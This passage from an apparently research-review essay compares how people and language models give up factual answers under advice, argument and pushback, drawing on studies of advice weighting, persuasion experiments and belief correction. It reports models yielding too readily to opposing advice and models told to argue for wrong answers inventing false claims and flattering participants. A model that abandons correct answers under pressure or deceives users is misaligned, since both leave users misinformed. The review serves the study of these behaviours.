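Asch suggested an experiment in which a person learns how a group judged the lines without meeting the group, which would be closer to the situation models face. Psychologists have since run such studies, but Bond and Smith left them out of their meta-analysis. Their averages of 25% and 29% therefore come only from people who believed the others were taking part alongside them.

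## Experiments in which people receive advice on factual questions

Unlike Asch's students, who had to disagree with people sitting beside them, participants in most advice experiments read one stranger's answer on a computer screen and decide in private whether to change their own. The adviser doesn't argue, and the researcher often pays participants for accurate answers, so they have little reason to follow the advice unless they think the adviser may know better. This setup removes most of the normative influence and makes it easier to work out when someone ought to give up an answer.

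### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists call the usual setup the judge-adviser design. A participant, the "judge", estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses 100, receives 200 as advice and settles on 130, the weight is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

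*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports an experiment in which 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their first estimate and one that another student had given in an earlier study, and gave a final estimate. A student who had dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 might see 1830. (It opened in 1869.) The average weight given to the advice was 0.27, meaning that students moved 27% of the way toward it, which would have taken that student to about 1885. The students earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, and their advisers were on average slightly more accurate than they were. Even so, 28 of the 30 gave the advice less than half the weight.

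Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found the same discounting in three earlier studies, reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Participants responded to the quality of advice but gave even good advice less weight than their own opinion. Advisers also lost a good reputation with participants more easily than they gained one.

The average is somewhat higher across the whole literature. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets covering 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. This may be a little too high, because the published studies showed signs of publication bias and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

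The description of the adviser had the largest effect on how far people moved toward the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the description suggested high-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. People probably do distinguish slightly between neutral and low quality, because the difference was statistically significant in Bailey and colleagues' analysis with several predictors (P = 0.037), although Bailey and colleagues conclude that people didn't distinguish between them.

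When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. This looks similar to the pattern in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where models yielded far more on personal choices than on plain facts. But the subjective group includes stock forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong, so the 55% doesn't measure attitudes alone.

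Like an average attitude shift, an average weight doesn't show how many people moved. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30 people out of 100 adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) accordingly give each person separate probabilities of declining advice, adopting it and compromising. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 20% were around a half and 22% were 0.7 or higher. The students ignored the advice completely in at most 58% of their answers, and probably in fewer, because weights of 0.3 or lower include small adjustments.

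People who knew more gave advice less weight. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students gave it a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half 0.33. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable participants also gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate (0.17 for distant advice and 0.33 for close advice), while the others gave distant advice about half the weight. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that discounting depends on both high confidence in one's first judgment and low trust in the advice.

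Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. That would explain why knowledgeable people, who have more reasons to recall, discount more. A rival explanation is that people think too highly of their own judgment. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested both explanations and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's estimates. Discounting therefore seems to depend on one of the estimates being one's own.

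### When one should switch

Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. Averaging improves estimates because the errors partly cancel. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is

*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²),

where *s* is the judge's typical error and *t* is the adviser's. Two equally accurate people should give each other a weight of 0.5, but a judge whose errors are half as large as the adviser's should give the advice only 0.2. As *Context of advice* points out, even equal weighting amounts to discounting if the adviser is an expert. The 48% for high-quality advice may therefore still be too low.

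Yaniv used the true dates to calculate which weight would have been best for each answer. These weights averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 that students gave. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%.

When a question has only two possible answers, a person can't compromise and has to keep their first answer or switch. As with the models choosing between latitudes, the person should switch if their confidence in the first answer, *p*, is lower than the adviser's accuracy, *a*. The adviser's disagreement multiplies the odds in favor of the first answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by (1 − *a*)/*a*.

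If the adviser is right 80% of the time, this factor is ¼. Someone who is 90% sure starts with odds of 9 to 1 and ends with 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, so they should keep their answer. Someone who is 70% sure starts with 7 to 3 and ends at about 37%, so they should switch.

Even perfect reasoning can therefore produce capitulations. For example, a person might answer 100 questions, be 70% sure of each answer, and get 70 right. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will wrongly dispute 14 of the 70 correct answers and rightly dispute 24 of the 30 wrong ones. If the person switches whenever the adviser disagrees, their capitulation rate is 20%, their repair rate is 80%, and their score rises from 70 to 80.

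The result changes if the experimenter decides what the adviser will answer. If the experimenter describes an adviser as 80% accurate but has the adviser dispute every correct answer, the same person will abandon all 70 correct answers. Many pushback experiments on models resemble this case because the scripted user always defends a wrong answer. These experiments rarely state how accurate the user is, so how much a model should defer depends on how reliable it can expect such users to be.

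The percentages above assume that the two people's errors are independent, but the decision about whose answer to accept doesn't depend on that assumption. Let *j* be the chance that both are right. When they disagree on a two-option question, either only the first person is right (probability *p* − *j*) or only the adviser is (probability *a* − *j*). The first person is more likely to be right whenever *p* is greater than *a*, regardless of *j*. But *p* and *a* must both apply to the kind of question being asked. A user who is right about 80% of trivia questions may be right about nearly all questions on capital cities.

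People don't follow such rules exactly, even when they have the information they need. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way dots were moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The study compared each decision with the best one a Bayesian reasoner could have made from the same information. Participants relied more on some advisers than others, which generally helped them, but they gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight. They did this even in an experiment where they were told how accurate they and the adviser were, and they lost the most with the best advisers.

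### Models that receive advice of stated accuracy

In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model chose between two latitudes for a place, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice attributed to a second model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first model's answer, disagreed with it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of the adviser's answer. The prompt that gave the advice also either showed the first model's own answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could combine any advice with any accuracy.

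They put 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 12B in all 36 combinations of these conditions. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. This let them measure confidence without leaving the model any memory of its first answer, which is impossible with people.

In the neutral condition, Gemma received no advice. It never changed its answer when it could see that answer, but it did so about 12% of the time when the answer was hidden (a rate implied by the reported averages). Across conditions, seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

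Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but the correct one only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. The effect of seeing the first answer also depended on its stated source. When the prompt attributed the first latitude answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

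At the same time, opposing advice reduced Gemma's confidence too much. When Gemma's own answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they note that simple deference to the adviser should also have inflated the effect of supporting advice.

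Gemma was told in the prompt that an adviser who is right 50% of the time on two-option questions is guessing. It should have ignored such an adviser, but when its answer was hidden, it usually switched unless it was at least 77% sure. With advisers who were 60% and 70% accurate, it should have switched only when its confidence was below 60% and 70%, respectively, but it usually switched until its confidence reached 92% and 96%.

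The two biases pull in opposite directions, and the balance differs between models.

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, own answer shown | Final confidence in first answer, own answer shown |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 25 points too low |
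| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

(The right-hand column compares the model's average confidence after opposing advice with the Bayesian figure. The OpenAI models answered harder questions, so that all the models had similar accuracy.)

Users normally talk to models that can see their earlier answers. In that condition, opposing advice influenced the smaller Gemma model slightly too little overall, the larger one about the right amount on average, and GPT-4o far too much. A model that overweights opposing advice therefore won't necessarily give in too easily in a conversation, because its tendency to keep its own answer may compensate.

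### Newer models

These models are now old, but research from 2026 with other experimental designs found both biases in newer ones. Huang and Zhang tested how much an earlier answer influences recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a model gives one verdict on a moral story 80% of the time, and the transcript shows that it gave the other, it would return to its usual verdict 80% of the time if it ignored the earlier answer. The models returned to their usual verdict only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored it, and even less often when the transcript also contained reasons for the unusual verdict.

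Reasons gave much less protection once someone disagreed. Adding the model's own reasons to its verdict reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by an average of only 3.1 percentage points, and filler text of the same length produced much of that reduction. If people discount advice because they can recall their own reasons, as Yaniv argues, models seem to keep their answers for a different reason. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

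In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested how advice influences twelve models in more than ten million trials. They first measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer, and then, in separate trials, showed it an answer from a source such as a user or a calculator. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its original odds by the strength of the new evidence. On arithmetic questions, the models gave too little weight to their original odds, behaving as if they had first raised them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 instead of 1.

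In the earlier example, raising odds of 9 to 1 to the power of 0.4 reduces them to about 2.4 to 1. Disagreement from an adviser who is 80% accurate then divides the odds by 4, leaving the model about 38% confident instead of 69%, so it would switch when it should have kept its answer.

The models sometimes adopted answers they could recognize as wrong, so lack of knowledge can't explain those switches. On logic tasks, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked only to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when answering the question. Kawada and Kellis also found that the same advice could help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong one had more correct answers to lose. Advice also helped Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants more. In his second experiment, it reduced their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable participants.

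Models also respond to descriptions of the adviser. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a human and another language model gave a model conflicting advice. On general yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test set, 91% of the model's changes were toward the human's advice when the prompt called the human an expert, and 40% when it called the human a friend. People in the advice experiments also moved further toward advisers who sounded more expert.

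### Setting models beside people

The human weight of 0.39 isn't enough to conclude that people discount advice while models overweight it, because it combines two things that Kumaran and colleagues measured separately: attachment to one's own answer and sensitivity to the adviser's. Someone strongly attached to their answer could move only 39% of the way toward the advice even if they were oversensitive to disagreement. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer from them, and Yaniv's students even saw theirs on the screen, so the fair comparison is with models that can see their own answer. Of the three such models whose confidence Kumaran and colleagues could measure, only GPT-4o clearly gave opposing advice too much influence overall.

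People and models are more alike in how they treat their own answers. Participants in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* stopped favoring one estimate when both belonged to other people, and Gemma stopped favoring the visible answer when it supposedly came from another model. This similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same, but it suggests that a comparison should let both people and models see their own first answers, or let neither see them.

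The weight of advice also can't be converted into a flip rate. Suppose someone estimates the latitude of Ban Pa Sak as 24, and an adviser tells them it is 16.8. With a weight of 0.3, they move to 21.8. That is still closer to 25.3 than to 16.8, so they would keep their answer on the two-option question. If they had started at 22, the same weight would have moved them to 20.4, and they would have switched. Bailey and colleagues left out choices between distinct options, so their average can't show how often people switch on questions like those in most experiments on models.

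### Changing answers without advice

People sometimes change an answer even when nobody has disputed it or offered another, so the judge-adviser experiments need a control for this too. In Yaniv's third experiment, participants gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the true date than to advice that pointed away from it. He suggests this was because they could recall more support for the helpful advice. But some may have had second thoughts that brought them closer to the truth, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no control group that revised its estimates without advice.

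Multiple-choice exams show what people do when they check their own answers. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, report that most people think they should stick with their first answer. But in nearly all the research, most changes are from wrong to right, and students who change answers usually improve their scores. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller attribute this mistaken belief partly to regret, because people blame themselves more for abandoning a correct answer than for failing to fix a wrong one.

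These results give the share of changes that help, which differs from a capitulation or repair rate. Suppose a student first gets 80 of 100 questions right, then corrects six mistakes and spoils three correct answers. Two thirds of the changes are improvements. The capitulation rate is 3.75% (three of the 80 correct answers), and the repair rate is 30% (six of the 20 wrong ones). Calculating these two rates requires also counting the answers that stayed the same.

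Students also choose which answers to reconsider. The Learning Scientists' *To Revise Your First Answer On A Multiple-Choice Test, Or Not* advises them to mark the answers they guessed and return to them later, because changing a guessed answer is more likely to help. It recommends marking them during the exam, since students identified their guesses less reliably when asked afterwards. By contrast, a no-pressure control for models usually repeats every question, including those the model answered with high confidence.

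Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received neutral advice, whereas students reviewing an exam do change some of theirs. But Gemma had to reply with only a final choice, so it could not work through the question again. A closer match to the exam would let the model choose which questions to reopen and reason about them before answering.

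## Experiments in which people are argued out of factual answers

In most advice experiments, the adviser only states an answer, whereas a user who disputes a model's answer often gives reasons and replies to objections. A few experiments put people in the model's position by asking them a checkable question and then having someone argue for a different answer.

The closest match to multi-turn pushback comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool. (It goes down.)

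Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not pay them for accuracy. Conversations averaged about six messages.

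When a question has only two options, an adviser who disputes a correct answer must be arguing for the wrong one. Jones and colleagues count capitulations and repairs together as "persuader success", but also report results separately for true and false answers.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed.

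### How often the adviser won

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had been especially unsure (average confidence 21%). The adviser won 79% of these conversations. It did about as well when arguing for a wrong answer (82%) as for a correct one (76%), so accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 47%.

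The first conversation was a harder test for the adviser because it concerned one of the participant's most confident answers. The adviser had no track record yet, so participants could judge it only by what it said. It persuaded 81% of those who had been wrong and 61% of those who had been right.

Some people would have changed their answers anyway. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared the adviser's success with a chance baseline of

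(1 − *c*)/2,

where *c* is the participant's confidence, written as a fraction. The formula assumes that a person who is certain never switches, while a person with no idea picks at random and so switches half the time. At 21% confidence the baseline is about 40%, so roughly half of the adviser's 79% could have been chance. At 90% confidence it is only 5%.

This baseline is weaker than a no-pressure control, because nobody answered a question twice without hearing from an adviser in between. It is probably too low for the most confident answers, since some of each person's highest ratings will be high by chance and would be lower on a second try.

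The table combines conversations from several of the experiments. It includes only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and the adviser's track record did not show whether it was right this time.

| Adviser | Conversation | Average confidence beforehand | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | First (Experiments 1–4) | 90% | 82% | 60% |
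| Model | Last (Experiments 1, 2 and 4) | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Another participant | First (Experiment 4) | 86% | 51% | 43% |
| Another participant | Last (Experiment 4) | 89% | 65% | 33% |

### How many people knew the answer

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people found difficult, which may help explain why the capitulation rate was as high as 60% among people who were 90% confident. Participants in Experiment 1 got 49% of the questions right, no better than chance. They weren't simply guessing, since some questions invite a particular mistake (only 19% of a trial group got the canoe question right). Even answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time.

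Many of the "correct" answers were therefore lucky, reached by guessing or faulty reasoning. Someone whose confident answers are right only 55% of the time would do better to follow any adviser who is right more often. Participants couldn't know how unreliable their confidence was, but those who gave up a lucky answer were still deferring on a question whose answer they didn't know.

Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 50% confident in their answers, the model was about equally likely to persuade those who were right (82%) and those who were wrong (83%). At 90% confidence, the estimates were 60% and 77%. Higher confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right, which suggests that some of them could see what was wrong with the model's argument.

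The experiments don't show how often people who knew the answer gave it up, because nobody had to explain their first answer. A rough calculation puts the rate anywhere from 0% to 60%. Suppose that people who were right by luck switched as often as people who were wrong, 77% of the time. If 78% of the confident correct answers were lucky, the overall rate would be 60% even if people who knew the answer never switched, because 0.78 × 0.77 is about 0.60. If none were lucky, people who knew the answer gave it up 60% of the time.

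### Whether people learn to distrust a wrong adviser

In Experiment 1, the adviser won 95% of the final conversations if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Participants rated the consistently wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still followed it on a question they were unsure about.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no difference. The adviser won 90% of final conversations after being right every time and 89% after being wrong every time.

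Experiment 3 is more informative about capitulation. The last question for each of its 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it. About half the students had no conversations and instead saw one line stating the assistant's answer without a reason. Jones and colleagues also randomly chose which students would learn the correct answers along the way.

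| What the participant received | Adviser's earlier record | Gave up the correct answer, with feedback | Gave up the correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One line | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One line | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser still talked 48% of people out of their most confident correct answer, compared with a baseline of about 3% for these answers. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. With about 50 people in each group, the 48% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

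The one-line message is close to a bare challenge that names another answer. Without feedback, it led 16–19% of people to give in, less than half the rate for conversations. These lower rates are therefore the better starting point for estimating how often people would give in to "No, it's Sydney", although the questions were harder than naming the capital of Australia.

Experiment 3 also shows how a flip rate and a rating shift can describe the same event. In these final conversations, participants' confidence moved an average of 39 points toward the adviser's answer, on a scale where a move from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other is 100 points. This is much larger than the 9.4-point shift produced by political conversations in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

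But someone who goes from 95% sure of one answer to 80% sure of the other moves about 88 points. If the 42% of participants who switched answers each moved that far, they would account for about 37 of the 39 points, which is most of the average.

### When the adviser is another person

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for some participants and with another participant for others. The human advisers received the same instructions to persuade and argued for an assigned answer, as the models did. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all learned the correct answers as they went along.

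The overall success rates, 83% for GPT-5 and 65% for people, include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the final conversations, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of participants who had been wrong and 63% of those who had been right. Human advisers persuaded 65% and 33% of these groups. GPT-5 was somewhat better at correcting errors and almost twice as successful at creating them. This pattern is not firmly established, because the gap between success in arguing for true answers and for false ones did not differ significantly between GPT-5 and human advisers.

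Human advisers were least successful when they argued for a false answer they had rejected. In those cases, they won 26% of final conversations, compared with 43% when they had chosen the false answer. People may find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false. GPT-5 showed less of this difficulty, and its messages were about four times as long.

Flattery may have helped the models too. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues looked for in a model's first message, only complimenting the participant's intelligence or reasoning predicted success, after they controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. This resembles normative influence, but the researchers did not vary flattery experimentally. GPT-5 was also very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

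### People who earned money for correct answers

Jones and colleagues' participants had little to lose by agreeing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that awarded £10 each to the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random.

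The questions included trivia, forecasts (such as whether the S&P 500 would rise), and questions with an invented wrong option (such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong).

| Persuader | Argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Another participant | Correct answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
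| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

(The last two columns don't match exactly because Liu and colleagues scored compliance on forecasts by the recent trend and accuracy by what actually happened.)

The 45.7% who followed Claude to a wrong answer is not a capitulation rate. Quiz takers gave only one answer, after the chat, and people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time anyway. To estimate capitulation, let *b* be accuracy without a persuader and *d* accuracy when the persuader argues for the wrong answer. If nobody moved away from the persuader's answer, the share of correct answers lost is

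(*b* − *d*)/*b*.

The corresponding repair rate is (*t* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *t* is accuracy when the persuader argues for the correct answer. Both formulas are best applied without the forecasting questions, because nobody knew the answers at the time. On the other questions, people working alone were right about 80% of the time. Claude lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer and raised it by about 14 when it argued for the correct one. The capitulation rate for Claude was therefore about 24% and the repair rate about 70%, compared with about 11% and 40% for human persuaders.

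A second study used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the correct answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The capitulation rate, calculated with the same formula, was about 23%, similar to the rate in the first study.

These rates are well below the 60% for confident answers in Jones and colleagues' first conversations. The money may have made people more careful, but the questions also differed. Liu and colleagues' participants could answer most of their questions without help, so fewer of their correct answers were lucky guesses, and people are unlikely to be argued out of an answer they know.

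Easier questions may also have helped people recognize a bad adviser. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for correct ones did not fall significantly. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer one time while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They became warier without feedback, unlike Jones and colleagues' participants. People probably need to know some of the answers before they can recognize an unreliable adviser.

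### Problems where the correct answer wins

An older line of research found that people who have the correct answer usually persuade those who don't. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) attributed this to demonstrability. An answer is demonstrable if someone can show that it is correct within a verbal or mathematical system that the group shares. The person who has the answer also needs enough ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

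In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested how people respond to arguments about reasoning problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

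Forty-two students in Paris solved three problems of this kind. After each, they read a short argument that another participant had given, and could change their answer. When the argument contradicted their answer, students moved from the wrong answer to the correct one in 18 of 40 cases (45%) and from the correct answer to the wrong one in none of 35.

An online experiment gave people a logic puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say this can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading the argument for "yes", and 62 of those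 65 could then explain why it was correct. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave up their answer.

Trouche and colleagues checked that the argument's content made the difference. They changed the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" was correct and showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. Only one of 26 people with the correct answer accepted it. In another version, they picked arguments at random from those earlier participants wrote, in case choosing the arguments themselves had favored the correct side. Of the people who were wrong, 49% switched, and again nobody who was right did.

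Across the first experiment and three online versions, participants gave up none of their 79 correct answers. With this sample, the true rate at which people do so could still be as high as about 4%, but not close to 60%.

Correct answers spread further through conversation than through a single written argument. Trouche and colleagues had students solve the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who were right rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups they analyzed, someone had already solved the puzzle, and all 11 adopted that person's answer, including five in which everyone else had agreed on the wrong one. They left out another group, which rejected the correct answer, "yes", because a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

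Even in mathematics, people with the correct answer don't always persuade others. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs of people solved easy math problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs chose the correct answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs chose the wrong one. Trouche and colleagues point out that in multiple-choice tests, some people pick the correct option by chance and so can't explain it to a confident partner.

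### Discussion in class

Discussion in ordinary courses also mostly moves students toward the correct answer. In peer instruction, a teacher asks a multiple-choice question, and students answer it alone, discuss it with their neighbors and answer again. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009) studied 16 such questions in an undergraduate genetics course. According to a summary by Bruff (2009), 52% of students answered correctly alone and 68% did after discussion. Of those who had been wrong, 42% switched to the correct answer.

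These figures also give a rough capitulation rate. About 20% of all students corrected a wrong answer after discussion (42% of the 48% who were wrong). Another 48% were right after discussion and must have been right from the start. Since 52% were right at first, about 4% of all students gave up a correct answer, which is about 8% of those who had one. Crouch and Mazur (2001) reported a similar imbalance in physics courses, where 59% of wrong answers became correct and 13% of correct answers became wrong.

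To test whether students had simply copied the neighbor who seemed to know best, Smith and colleagues then asked a new question about the same concept. Students answered it alone, and 73% got it right. On the hardest questions, the share of correct answers rose from 16% before discussion to 32% after it and 54% on the new question. Understanding improved even in groups where nobody had known the answer at first, so copying can't be the whole explanation. However, the study had no group that spent the same time thinking alone. Bruff notes that such a group would have shown how much of the gain came from discussion.

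### Why the results differ

The capitulation rate was zero in Trouche and colleagues' experiments with written arguments, about 8% in the genetics course, about 24% when Claude misled paid quiz takers, and 60% when a model disputed participants' confident answers in Jones and colleagues' study. Part of this variation comes from how researchers decided who was right at the start. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer to the Linda puzzle as correct only if the person could justify it, which excluded lucky guesses, while Jones and colleagues counted anyone who had picked the right one of two options.

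The listener's ability to check the argument also matters. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 5 cents can add $0.05 and $1.05. But Jones and colleagues also asked participants whether lightning or plane crashes kill more people each year, and someone who hears an invented statistic about this in a five-minute chat can't check it. Models also yielded more often to claims that took more work to refute.

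If people tell true answers from false ones by examining the reasons, true answers should lose their advantage when no reasons are given. Jones and colleagues found this in Experiment 3. During the first four rounds without feedback, models in conversation won 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones, while one-line messages won 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones. Similarly, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

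A proof is not enough to persuade someone who can't follow it. Jones and colleagues' participants also discussed whether 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, and the proof takes only a few lines, but advisers had more success arguing that it doesn't than that it does.

The persuaders differed too. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, the wrong arguments came from people who had made the mistake themselves. One said that the ball must cost 10 cents because the bat costs $1, an error that anyone who has solved the problem has already avoided. In contrast, a model told to mislead can invent new evidence. When Jones and colleagues' models argued for a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Claude told one of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, who was not allowed to look it up, that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was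 Captain Cook's ship.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when people disagree but have a common incentive. Students in a genetics class have one because they all want the correct answer. People answering questions have no such incentive in common with a persuader who earns a bonus for each of their wrong answers, or with a model instructed to deceive them.

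In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people and GPT-5 argued about the same set of questions, which gives some idea of how much the persuader matters. The capitulation rate was 63% when GPT-5 argued for the wrong answer and 33% when a person did. The capitulation to human persuaders probably reflects lucky guesses and claims that participants couldn't check.

One of the questions pits a skilled persuader against a demonstrable answer. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When was the jar half full? The answer is day 9, because a starter that doubles daily was half as big the day before, but day 5 is tempting. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, although its instructions told it never to change its answer. This question produced almost half of all concessions by models. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations,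 but Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question by then, so nobody knows whether it could have talked people out of day 9.

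## Experiments that correct people's false beliefs

Almost all experiments on people's false beliefs push people toward the truth. In some, researchers give people false information, withdraw it and measure how much of its effect remains. Others correct misconceptions that people already hold. People's reputation for clinging to false beliefs comes largely from the first kind, and it can give the impression that people change their minds too rarely while models change theirs too easily.

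### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In the belief perseverance experiments by Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of sensitivity to others. The experimenters gave them false scores and later explained that the scores were random. Participants understood and accepted this explanation, but those with high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better next time, than those with low scores did. Observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the participants.

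Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) explain in *Perseverance of Social Theories* why a full retraction makes a good test. If all the evidence for a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to what it was before the person saw that evidence. In an ordinary disagreement, nobody can say exactly how much a person should change their mind.

Their own experiment tested 70 Stanford students. Sixty of them read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of these students and the cautious one for the rest. The students wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the evidence was fictitious and that the researchers did not know the true relationship. Finally, the students estimated how often successful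 and failed firefighters would choose the risky option. The table shows the difference between the two estimates, in percentage points.

| What the two cases suggested | Evidence not withdrawn | Evidence withdrawn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful firefighters take more risks | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Successful firefighters take fewer risks | −14.2 | −1.3 |

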